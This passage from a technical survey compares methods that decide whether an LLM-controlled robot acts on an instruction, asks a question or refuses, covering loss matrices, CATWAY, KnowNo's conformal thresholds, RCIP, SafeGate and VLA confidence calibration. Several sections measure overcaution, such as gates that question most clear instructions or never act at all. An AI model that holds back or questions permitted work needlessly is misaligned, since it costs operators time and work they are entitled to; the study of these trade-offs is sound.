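| 0.87, 0.07, 0.02, 0.04 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 3.69 | Ask |
| 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.70 | 14.40 | 1.65 | 0.95 | Refuse |

Between the first row and the second, p(clear) falls by only 0.03, but p(unsafe) rises from 0.01 to 0.04, which doubles the cost of acting. A single threshold on p(clear) can't account for how the remaining probability is divided between ambiguous and unsafe. At p(clear) = 0.87, the robot should act if the remaining 0.13 is all ambiguous (5 × 0.13 = 0.65) and ask if it is all unsafe (18 × 0.13 = 2.34).

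If the only alternative to "clear" is "unsafe", the robot acts when p(clear) is above 18/19, or about 0.95, and refuses when it is below 2/5. The robot never refuses an instruction only because it is ambiguous, since asking about an ambiguous instruction costs 0 and refusing one costs 3. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to u changes the weight 18 to u − 2 and leaves the condition for refusing unchanged, so the robot asks more often but doesn't refuse more often.

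### When a question is worth its cost

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision that follows. Suppose an instruction is equally likely to mean M5 or M6, a wrong bolt costs 5 and a question costs 1. Guessing costs 2.5 on average. A reliable answer removes that cost, so the question is worth asking. If the choice is instead between two bins of identical bolts from different suppliers, the robot is just as uncertain, but guessing costs nothing and the answer is worthless. A robot that asks whenever its uncertainty is high would ask in both cases. Derner removed 55 pairs of kitchen instructions from the test material because the choice was between interchangeable pieces of tableware.

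Derner expresses the same idea as a condition on the whole exchange. Asking is best when the cost of the question, plus the expected cost of the decision after the reply, is less than the cost of either acting or refusing now. A question that costs 1 therefore can't be the best choice in the first bolt example, where acting costs 0.61, but it can be in the second, where acting costs 1.21.

The "ask" row of the loss matrix is a simplified version of this calculation. Asking about an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 0, because the question was needed. Asking about an unsafe one has a loss of 2, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. One of those 2 units corresponds to a robot that gives in one time in twenty (20 × 1/20 = 1). Derner also tried estimating the follow-up losses from calibration data, but this slightly increased the loss over whole exchanges on the household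 test, from 0.615 to 0.637 per instruction.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of a question by simulation. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate several things the user might want and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to each candidate question, updates the weights and scores the best action that would follow. The assistant asks only if this score, minus the cost of the question and answer, exceeds the score for acting immediately.

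The tests of REVOIR used cooking tasks in a text simulation, where a simulated user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Asking at every opportunity scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR.

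The value of a question also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. If the operator can correct a wrong pick at a cost of 1.5 before the bolt goes into the product, guessing between M5 and M6 has an average cost of 0.75, which is less than the cost of a question. In a question-answering test where users could correct the assistant, REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections, while the other methods needed more. Language models simulated the users in both tests, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. On a robot, this reasoning applies only to actions that someone can easily undo.

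### Why unanimous votes can keep a robot from acting

The loss matrix needs probabilities, and after a unanimous vote these depend entirely on ν, the pseudo-count added to each condition. Ten votes for "clear" give that condition a weight of 10 + ν and each of the others a weight of ν. With these weights, acting costs (5 + 3 + 20)ν = 28ν, and asking costs (10 + ν) + ν + 2ν = 10 + 4ν. The gate therefore acts only if

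ν < 10/24 ≈ 0.417.

This bound corresponds to a confidence of about 0.89. If ν is below the bound, the gate acts on every unanimous "clear" vote. If ν is above it, the gate asks about every unanimous "clear" vote, and the robot never acts because no vote can be stronger.

This happened to two of Derner's six model configurations. Fitting ν to household instructions gave 0.562 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.447 for Gemma 4 31B, both without a reasoning step. The caution was defensible on household instructions, where about a fifth of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. None were wrong in the two new domains, so every question was unnecessary. The vote-only gate had a cost of 0.271 per instruction there, compared with 0.094 for simply asking Gemma what to do.

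Which configurations failed depended partly on chance. When Derner resampled the calibration data, ν exceeded the bound in 51% of resamples for Gemma, 97% for Haiku, and 41% for GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, whose fitted value of 0.398 was just within the bound. It never exceeded the bound for the three models with a reasoning step. A developer can run this check before deployment, without labels from the new site.

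CATWAY avoids the problem by combining the vote with the model's graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression predicts the probability of each condition from the logarithms of the four vote probabilities and the three scores, so unanimous votes can lead to different responses. In the new domains, this gate acted on 89% to 100% of the unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the configuration.

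The scores matter most when the vote carries little information. Leaving them out raised the cost in the new domains from 0.028 to 0.254 for Gemma without reasoning, but changed nothing on any test set for Gemma with reasoning. The scores can't replace the vote, because dropping the vote raised the average cost on calibration data from 0.251 to 0.475.

### How CATWAY performed

Derner tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The gate was fitted to 432 household instructions and then frozen. The test sets were:

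- 441 other household instructions.
- 181 instructions for two new robots, an arm in a production cell and an indoor delivery robot. Derner wrote each task in a clear, an ambiguous, an infeasible and an unsafe version.
- 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark that Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) introduced in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*. It includes requests such as "Go to the chair" in a home with several chairs and "Go to the piano" in a home without one, but no unsafe instructions.

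Several comparison methods involve no fitting. The direct prompt has the model answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and the cost-aware prompt also states the loss matrix. The unguarded agent writes a plan, and its first step counts as the decision. A second version of this agent adds a program that checks the plan against numeric safety limits. The rule cascade uses three yes-or-no questions, about danger, feasibility and ambiguity.

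Four other gates were fitted to the same 432 instructions as CATWAY. One uses the vote alone with the loss matrix. Under the top-probability threshold, the robot acts on the most likely condition if its probability is high enough and otherwise asks. The conformal set rule builds a set of plausible conditions from the vote, and the fuzzy rule base applies three rules to the graded scores. CATWAY-Lite replaces the ten votes with one set of stated probabilities.

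The table gives the mean cost per instruction over the six configurations, and the share of clear household instructions that each method carried out.

| Method | Model calls | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV | Clear household instructions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 72% |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 71% |
| Vote only | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 | 54% |
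| Top-probability threshold | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 | 80% |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 86% |
| Fuzzy rule base | 1 | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.117 | 71% |
| Rule cascade | 3 | 0.477 | 0.397 | 0.313 | 78% |
| TRUST-NAV's own gate | 1 | 0.601 | 0.171 | 0.193 | 82% |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 91% |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 92% |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 90% |
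| Agent with checker | 1 | 0.828 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 89% |

Derner compared CATWAY with the direct prompt, the cost-aware prompt and the unguarded agent, running 18 significance tests per test set. CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in all 18 on household instructions, 9 on the new robots and 10 on TRUST-NAV, and it was never significantly higher. But the two prompts and the unguarded agent used no labelled examples, so the other fitted gates are a fairer comparison. On the new robots and TRUST-NAV, CATWAY did not differ significantly from the conformal set rule or the top-probability threshold. On household instructions, its advantage over those two was significant only for Haiku and Gemma without reasoning.

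CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any configuration. Out of 852 decisions on them, it refused 849 at once and asked about 3. The vote-only gate, the conformal set rule and TRUST-NAV's gate also executed none, and the direct prompt executed only one, so this result doesn't distinguish CATWAY from them. With no failures in 142 cases, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate for a single configuration is 2.1%.

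The direct prompt's only unsafe execution was in the new domains, so the matrix entry of 20 for unsafe executions did not contribute to its high household cost. More than four fifths of that cost came from wrong responses to ambiguous and infeasible instructions, where CATWAY reduced the cost most.

CATWAY takes up the operator's time by holding back clear instructions. It carried out an average of about 132 of the 183 clear household instructions, compared with about 168 for the direct prompt. The ones it held back account for at least two fifths of its remaining cost. Only 41% of the household test instructions were clear, and the share may be much higher in a real workplace. If error rates stayed the same and every clear instruction that a method held back led to a question, the direct prompt would have the lower cost once roughly 85% of instructions were clear. CATWAY also needs eleven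 model calls per decision instead of one.

The tests used only written scenes and small, inexpensive models. The replies to the robot's questions were scripted, whereas real people may give partial or wrong answers. An AI assistant drafted the new-robot instructions, and one person checked the labels. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using calibration data alone, but defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, so the figures may somewhat overstate its performance. The loss matrix was fixed before the test answers were scored.

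### Who should set the costs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the costs these methods rely on are usually unknown. The values in Derner's matrix did not come from operators of a real cell.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, because doubling every cost leaves every decision unchanged. A site can therefore set the costs by agreeing on trade-offs, such as how many needless questions it would accept to prevent one wrong bolt. The developer is poorly placed to decide this alone. A manager can estimate the cost of a stopped line, and the technician bears the risk of being hit, so both should have a say.

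It helps to show these people the cost at which a decision would change. The robot acts in the first bolt example if an unsafe execution costs less than 53, and in the second if it costs less than 14. With a cost of 10 it would act in both cases, with 20 only in the first, and with 100 in neither. If the people responsible disagree about whether the cost should be 10 or 20, they can look at cases like the second and decide whether they would want the robot to ask a question.

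CATWAY's advantage over the three unfitted methods did not depend much on the exact costs. Derner recomputed the decisions under ten other cost matrices, with unsafe executions costing between 5 and 100 and questions costing up to three times their original value. CATWAY still had a lower cost in at least 17 of 18 comparisons on household instructions and at least 15 of 18 for the new robots. On TRUST-NAV, it had a lower cost in only 8 of 18 when the cost of questions was halved.

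An injury is hard to fit into such a matrix. A cost of 20 is far too low if the arm could break someone's ribs. If the site chooses 10,000 instead, and the other probabilities stay as in the first bolt example, the robot can act only if p(unsafe) is below about 1 in 20,000. A model fitted to 432 instructions, 95 of them unsafe, can't estimate such a small probability reliably, and confirming that the failure rate is that low would take about 60,000 decisions without a failure. Rules that protect people from injury are therefore better enforced separately, for instance with a speed limit that applies whenever a sensor detects someone in the zone, regardless of the gate's output.

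### Telling the model the costs

A simpler alternative is to put the loss matrix in the prompt and let the model choose. This cost-aware prompt reduced the mean household cost from 0.827 to 0.573 and nearly halved the cost for the new robots. CATWAY's cost was still significantly lower for all six configurations on household instructions, but elsewhere only for Haiku and Luna without reasoning. With the cost-aware prompt, the models executed five unsafe instructions in 852 decisions, including one after the scripted person confirmed it. CATWAY executed none, but five is too few to show a reliable difference.

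DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the same choice in five kinds of recorded human decisions, including loan approval and autonomous driving. Language models differed markedly in how they implicitly weighed the cost of acting against the cost of escalating to a person. Prompt changes mainly helped models that reason before answering. Training models on worked examples of the reasoning gave the most robust results, which carried over to cost ratios and kinds of decisions that were not in the training data.

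The main weakness of a prompt is that the threshold is hidden inside the model. If the site changes its costs, the developer must query the model again and check whether its behaviour changed by the right amount. With CATWAY, the developer can compute the new decisions from the stored probabilities. Derner considers the cost-aware prompt a reasonable choice when the model reliably follows stated costs and calls are expensive.

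### Thresholds set by hand

Some robot gates use thresholds set by hand or from a percentile, without accounting for how serious each error would be. CLARA, by Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), has a language model plan the same command 15 times with different examples and a shuffled list of objects, and measures how much the plans differ. A command counts as uncertain if its plans differ by more than the 80th percentile for clear commands. For an uncertain command, the robot asks the model whether the robot can do the task. If so, it treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user for details. Otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

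A threshold at the 80th percentile will count about one clear command in five as uncertain, whether a wrong action would spill some water or break a machine. The second step can't correct this, because it can only label a command "ambiguous" or "infeasible". CLARA sorted commands into the three classes with 71% accuracy using InstructGPT and 45% using a small LLaMA model. CLARA has no class for unsafe commands.

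SafeGate, by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, concentrates on danger. A language model lists the hazards of a command, rates their severity and notes any missing information. The system matches each hazard to a template of protective conditions that people have written in advance. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

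1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
2. Defer to a person if nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if critical information is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

On its developers' benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones, but deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o with a plain prompt deferred 91.3% of the ambiguous tasks but authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. An operator who wanted something in between could change SafeGate's severity threshold or its rules, but the rules don't account for how bad a needless question would be. They also depend on the language model's labels, such as "critical" or "uncertain", which SafeGate doesn't calibrate.

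Sobczak and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds for TRUST-NAV's gate by hand, using a small validation set. A language model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for mentioning things that don't exist (nonexistence) and for contradicting the map. The robot refuses if the nonexistence score is above 0.80 or the contradiction score is above 0.85, and asks a question if the ambiguity score is above 0.40. If none of these applies, its response depends on the overall risk, which is 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × nonexistence + 0.3 × contradiction. The robot acts if the risk is at most 0.30, asks if it is above 0.30 but at most 0.70, and refuses if it is higher.

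These settings have odd consequences. If the nonexistence score is 0.7 and the other two are 0, the risk is 0.28 and the robot sets off for an object that probably isn't there. If only the contradiction score is above 0, the robot acts at scores up to 0.85 and refuses at higher ones, without asking a question at any score. Derner found that the experiment code used a stricter limit of 0.10 for acting, so the robot would ask a question in the first case.

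In their own tests, Sobczak and colleagues found that the gate recognised 87.8% of ambiguous instructions, while a simple language-model planner recognised 78.0%. But the gate chose the right response slightly less often overall (84.0% compared with 85.0%), and it produced a correct plan for only 42.6% of multi-step tasks, compared with the planner's 80.3%.

Derner's comparison suggests that hand-set values can work well in the setting where they were chosen but poorly elsewhere. On TRUST-NAV, the hand-set gate had a lower cost than CATWAY for both Gemma configurations. For the two new robots, its average cost was more than three times CATWAY's.

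## Setting thresholds from a promised error rate

People who disagree about how serious an error is may still agree on how many errors they will accept. Conformal prediction turns that number into a threshold. It uses past cases with known answers to build a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language-model planners with KnowNo. A robot running KnowNo acts if the set contains only one option and otherwise asks a person.

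### How KnowNo finds its cut-off

1. The planner lists four possible next steps for an instruction. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
2. The planner picks an option by its letter, and the software reads the probability of each of the five letters.
3. The developer repeats this for 400 cases in which the right option is known. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability of the right option, so a high score means that the planner thought the right option unlikely.
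4. The developer sorts the N scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate ε, the cut-off is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 cases and ε = 0.15, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the developer takes the 341st smallest score.
5. At work, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 minus the cut-off.

Suppose the 341st score is 0.92. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.08. If the planner assigns 0.84 to M6, 0.11 to M5 and 0.04 to M8, the robot keeps M5 and M6 and asks, "M5 or M6?" If the planner assigns 0.93 to M6 and 0.05 to M5, the robot keeps only M6 and fetches it.

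This works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when the developer sorts its score in with the other 400. The chance that it lands in the first 341 places is 341/401, or just over 85%. The argument holds even if the probabilities are uncalibrated or the planner is poor. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right option. This is unrelated to a gate's coverage, which is the share of cases in which the robot acts.

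The 85% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With the cut-off at the 341st score, nearly half of those sets would leave the robot slightly below 85%. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure that their one set would give at least 85%. With 400 cases, this moves the cut-off to the 357th score and raises the average rate to about 89%.

Stricter error rates require more cases, because the threshold's rank can't be higher than the number of scores. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, or 459 for 99% confidence that the particular set of cases will achieve that rate. With fewer, the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

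The multiple-choice format matters too. When Ren and colleagues used the probability of each whole sentence instead of the probability of its letter, the robot asked about every instruction that contained a vague number, compared with 79% when they used letters. Correcting for sentence length didn't help.

### Tasks with several steps

If a task has five steps and the set at each step contains the right option 85% of the time, all five sets contain the right option about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), assuming the steps are independent. In practice they aren't, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

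KnowNo therefore gives each calibration task a single score, based on the step where the right option had the lowest probability. If the right options had probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.80, the task's score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The developer sorts these task scores as before and uses the resulting cut-off at every step. A task's lowest probability passes the cut-off exactly when all its steps do, so the 85% now applies to whole tasks.

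The robot asks more often as a result, because the hardest steps determine how many options it has to keep. Labelling also takes longer. Ren and colleagues needed about 4 hours for 400 cases with several steps, compared with 1.5 hours for single steps.

### Success and help rates in KnowNo's tests

In simulation, a robot arm followed three kinds of unclear instruction to move blocks and bowls. Each kind had 200 trials, and the target success rate was 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help with 18% of the instructions that used unusual names, 69% of those with vague directions and 79% of those with vague numbers.

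The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options, most probable first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. It needed more help than KnowNo to reach the same success rate, as much as 24% more at some levels. Another baseline, which had the model list the options that might be right, completed only 35% of the tasks with vague directions.

Two tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods per trial according to a person's partly stated tastes, and in the other, a mobile robot fetched and put away things in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans so that their help rates could be compared.

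| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, but someone had to be available for most trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because its movements failed about 14% of the time. The guarantee applies to the choice of plan, so a site that needs 85% of its tasks completed has to allow for failed movements separately.

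### What the guarantee leaves out

A robot can reach an average of 85% and still fail nearly every time on one group of cases. Suppose 90% of instructions are routine and the rest are unusual. If the robot's sets contain the right option for 94% of the routine instructions but only 4% of the unusual ones, the overall rate is still 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 4% = 85%. A developer who knows which group matters can calibrate the threshold for that group separately, if there are enough labelled cases.

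Nor does the guarantee put the robot's act-only precision at 85%. The 85% includes cases in which the robot asked, and these are usually the ones where a person saves it from a mistake. If the robot acts alone in a share c of cases, the guarantee implies only

act-only precision ≥ 1 − ε/c.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 household instructions, some of them hazardous. The success rate was 84.5%, close to the 85% target. But the robot acted without asking in only 22.5% of cases, and 35.3% of those decisions were wrong or overconfident, so its act-only precision was about 65%. To guarantee 95% precision at 25% coverage, the developer would need an error rate of 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%.

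The error rate also counts every error equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts a metal bowl in a microwave. In another test with only safety-critical instructions, KnowNo succeeded 83% of the time by the usual measure, but 64% of its sets included an unsafe option, which the person answering the robot's question has to notice.

The guarantee assumes that the person the robot asks always answers correctly. If the kitchen robot asks in 67% of cases and 5% of the answers are wrong, its success rate could fall by more than 3 percentage points.

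Even a set with one option doesn't mean the instruction was clear. Someone asked the kitchen robot to "put the soda in the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

### How a weak model meets the target

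A planner that gave all five options a probability of 0.2 would still satisfy the guarantee. Every option would stay in the set, so the robot would ask the person to choose every time.

Weak language models come close to this. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Liang and colleagues found a larger effect in their household test:

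| Model in KnowNo | Success | Help rate | Clear instructions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% |

A buyer who sees only the success rate can't tell these two robots apart. The help rate alone isn't enough either, since a robot that receives many ambiguous instructions should ask often. The most informative figure is the share of clear instructions that the robot questions.

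### Getting the same rate with fewer questions

Liang and colleagues' method, introspective planning, improves the planner's reasoning before applying the cut-off. People first mark the valid options for a few hundred example instructions, and the language model writes an explanation of why they are valid. For each new instruction, the software finds the three most similar examples and puts them in the prompt. With GPT-4, the method raised the success rate from 84.5% to 87.5%, cut the help rate from 77.5% to 63%, and reduced the share of clear instructions that the robot questioned from 51.3% to 6.4%.

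The same planner did better still when it named the valid options with no conformal step. It succeeded in 96.5% of cases, asked a question in 67.5%, and never questioned a clear instruction. Liang and colleagues note that this version has no guarantee. But testing any fixed gate on new cases also supports a claim about its average success. With 193 successes in 200 cases, a developer can be 99% confident that the true rate is at least about 92%, assuming, as before, that future cases resemble the tested ones. That figure is slightly too high if the developer used these cases to pick the best of several methods. Conformal prediction adds a way to choose the success rate in advance.

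Developers can also train the planner to produce smaller conformal sets. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model this way and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines.

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, limit the help rate as well as the error rate. Their method, RCIP, predicts what a person might want and works out the robot's best action for each possibility. The robot asks only if those actions differ. For example, it doesn't ask whether a carrot belongs with "vegetables" or "produce" if both mean the same bin.

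To calibrate RCIP, the developer tries 2,000 cut-offs with each of five values of T for temperature scaling. A statistical test on 400 labelled cases then selects the combinations that meet both limits, with at most a 1% chance of selecting one that doesn't. If no combination passes, the developer has to relax a limit, improve the predictor or collect more data. For tasks with several steps, the guaranteed maximum help rate is the sum of the two limits, because a wrong action can lead to situations that the calibration data didn't include. To guarantee at most 40% help with a 15% error rate, the developer therefore has to calibrate for 25% help.

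The table compares RCIP with KnowNo at a target of 85% in the two simulations and 75% on the real arms.

| Test | Success without help | KnowNo: success, help | RCIP: success, help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles in narrow hallways, simulated | 59% | 87%, 58% | 86%, 27% |
| Moving around a person at home, simulated | 61% | 88%, 58% | 86%, 0% |
| Sorting household objects, real arm | 58% | 75%, 98% | 76%, 87% |
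| Sorting with two real arms | 40% | 75%, 93% | 75%, 85% |

The gains on real arms were much smaller than in simulation, and the robots still asked in most trials. In the simulated home, success rose from 61% to 86% with help in 0% of tasks. A question can rescue only the task in which the robot asks it, so something else must account for the gain. It may be the temperature, which can change the robot's first choice because RCIP adds up the probabilities of all intentions that lead to the same action. The hallway figures are consistent, since 59% plus 27% is 86%.

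RCIP, like KnowNo, assumes that the robot can carry out the action it selects. Yuan and colleagues use conformal prediction to also check this assumption. The robot samples ten possible movements, a learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes those results. A second vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as one of its options. If only that option passes the cut-off, the robot asks a person to take over the controls and show it the movement.

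With the calibrated method, people had to intervene in 6% of the time steps when a real arm placed cups in bins. They intervened in 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and in 16% when disagreement among several copies of the movement network triggered the request. For inserting a block into a hole, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. The target was 85%, but with only 80 calibration cases, the true rate for one set could easily be anywhere from 77% to 92%. The guarantee also depends on accurate predictions of outcomes.

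### When conditions change

Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after every round of retraining, because retraining changes how the robot moves and the old calibration cases no longer match its behaviour. Other changes are harder to notice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that conformal guarantees don't strictly hold once a robot is at work, because the surroundings and the operator's behaviour change, hardware wears and sensors drift.

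A small change in conditions weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a method that decides when optimisation software can stop, that a shift of size ρ lowers the guaranteed rate by at most ρ. Here ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. The same reasoning applies to a robot, although the operator seldom knows ρ. If 10% of instructions in the bolt cell start to concern a new M10 bolt and the rest stay as they were, ρ is 0.1, and a guarantee of 85% falls to 75%.

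In the household tests by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 succeeded in 80% of 100 cases with unfamiliar objects and instructions, below its target of 85%. KnowNo with GPT-4 reached 85%. A hundred cases are too few to tell whether the GPT-3.5 shortfall was real or due to chance.

A robot can adjust its own calibration if the developer knows what is likely to change and can measure it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a method for robots that plan paths among moving obstacles. The robot measures a quantity such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial data for that density. The planner calibrates on these data and adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real traffic. The method kept robots safe under several kinds of shift in a simulator, but it can't prepare a robot for changes in things it doesn't measure.

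*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about how conditions change. Its algorithm, OCPQ, is for systems that get no feedback on their own decisions and learn the right answer only when they hand a case to a person. OCPQ chooses these cases at random, regardless of the system's confidence, so that the answers represent all cases and not just the difficult ones. It uses each answer to work out how every candidate cut-off would have performed, then favours those that would have kept the right option in a small set.

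Over T decisions, OCPQ queries on a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 decisions or 1% of a million. Its rate of correct sets can fall short of the target by an amount that shrinks at the same pace. With eleven candidate cut-offs, the worst-case average shortfall is about 0.41 over 1,000 decisions and 0.04 over a million. In the paper's experiments, the rate was sometimes well above the guaranteed minimum, but a robot that makes a few hundred decisions a day would need years before that minimum came close to the target. The proof also requires that the system's decisions have no effect on later cases, whereas a robot arm that drops a bolt changes the situation it faces next. Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on datasets, not on robots.

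### Choosing between an error rate and a loss matrix

The two kinds of threshold can lead to opposite decisions. In the bolt example, the conformal cut-off is 0.08. If a wrong bolt costs 5 and a question costs 1, the robot acts under the cost-based rule only when its confidence is above 0.8.

| Planner's probabilities | Conformal rule | Cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| M6 0.75, four others 0.0625 each | Acts, because only M6 is left | Asks, because acting would cost 1.25 on average |
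| M6 0.90, M5 0.09, others 0.01 in total | Asks, because M5 is also left | Acts, because acting would cost 0.50 on average |

The conformal rule depends on whether a second option is still plausible, while the cost-based rule depends on the total chance of an error. If the probabilities are calibrated, the cost-based rule has the lower cost in both rows. If they aren't, its cost estimates are wrong, but the conformal rule still meets its promised error rate on average.

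An error-rate target suits a job in which the errors are about equally bad, the robot can only act or ask, and someone is always available to answer. Sorting returned goods into bins is an example, especially if a contract specifies the share of items that may end up in the wrong bin. The developer needs a few hundred labelled cases from that site, and new ones when the goods change. Before agreeing to the target, the developer should measure how often the robot asks for help on these cases, because a weak planner may meet the target only by asking about nearly everything.

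Thresholds are better set from losses than from a promised error rate when some errors are much worse than others, when the robot must also be able to refuse, or when the loss from asking a question varies during the day. Derner favours calibrated probabilities because they work with any loss matrix, whereas a conformal guarantee covers sets of labels and not the losses from the resulting actions. Either approach can become less reliable when the setting changes, although in Derner's tests the conformal rule did about as well as CATWAY in new settings.

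A developer can also use costs to choose the error rate. The developer runs the conformal gate on labelled cases at several rates, such as 5%, 10% and 15%, counts the wrong actions and questions at each, and picks the rate with the lowest total cost. The developer then needs to check the chosen rate on fresh cases.

An error-rate target is no better suited than a loss matrix to protecting people from injury. A target of 1 error in 20,000 would require at least 19,999 labelled cases, all from the same conditions, before the robot could act on any instruction without asking.

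## Pausing and stopping while the robot is moving

A gate that checks an instruction runs once, before the robot moves. While the arm is carrying the bolt, new confidence values arrive several times a second, nobody knows until the end whether the run will succeed, and stopping can itself do harm.

How often a new value arrives depends on the VLA. In tests of the failure detector *FailureSpot* (2026), OpenVLA planned and carried out one action at a time. π0, a VLA that uses flow matching, planned 50 actions and carried out five before planning again, so it moved through those five without updating its decision.

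Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of its checks, and a run contains 50 checks. If the checks were independent, the monitor would stop about 40% of good runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Neighbouring checks tend to agree, so the true share would be lower, but the developer still has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per run rather than per check.

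*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why action probabilities are only an indirect guide to success. If demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm travels, a VLA trained on their movements will give neither action a high probability, although either one leads to success.

### Confidence before the first movement

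Zollo and Zemel tested OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects such as bowls and groceries. Each OpenVLA movement has seven dimensions (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper). They used the average probability of the seven chosen tokens, one per dimension, as their confidence value. They used three sets of 500 trials and three versions of the model, two of them compressed.

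The robot's confidence before the first movement was better calibrated where it succeeded more often. For the six combinations with published figures, the success rate and the calibration error add up to between 0.90 and 0.94. If most of the error was overconfidence, the model was 90% to 94% confident in every set of tasks, and calibration improved only because the success rate came closer to its confidence.

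Small changes in wording can shift a VLA's confidence, so Zollo and Zemel had a language model rephrase each instruction 20 times and averaged the 20 confidence values. This prompt ensemble improved all 36 of their measurements and cut the ECE by more than 20% on average. The table shows the results for the uncompressed model. Its last column gives the Brier score for a constant confidence equal to the success rate on that set of tasks, which is known only after the tasks are run.

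| Tasks | Success | ECE: one prompt, 20 prompts | Brier: one prompt, 20 prompts | Brier: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088, 0.052 | 0.150, 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060, 0.039 | 0.108, 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151, 0.115 | 0.207, 0.197 | 0.183 |

The constant does about as well as the ensemble or better, so confidence before the first movement was almost useless to a gate for separating good runs from bad ones. The ensemble can also be slow. *VLAConf* reports 713 milliseconds per confidence value for it, compared with 65 milliseconds for a single prompt, although Zollo and Zemel expect little delay if the prompts run in parallel.

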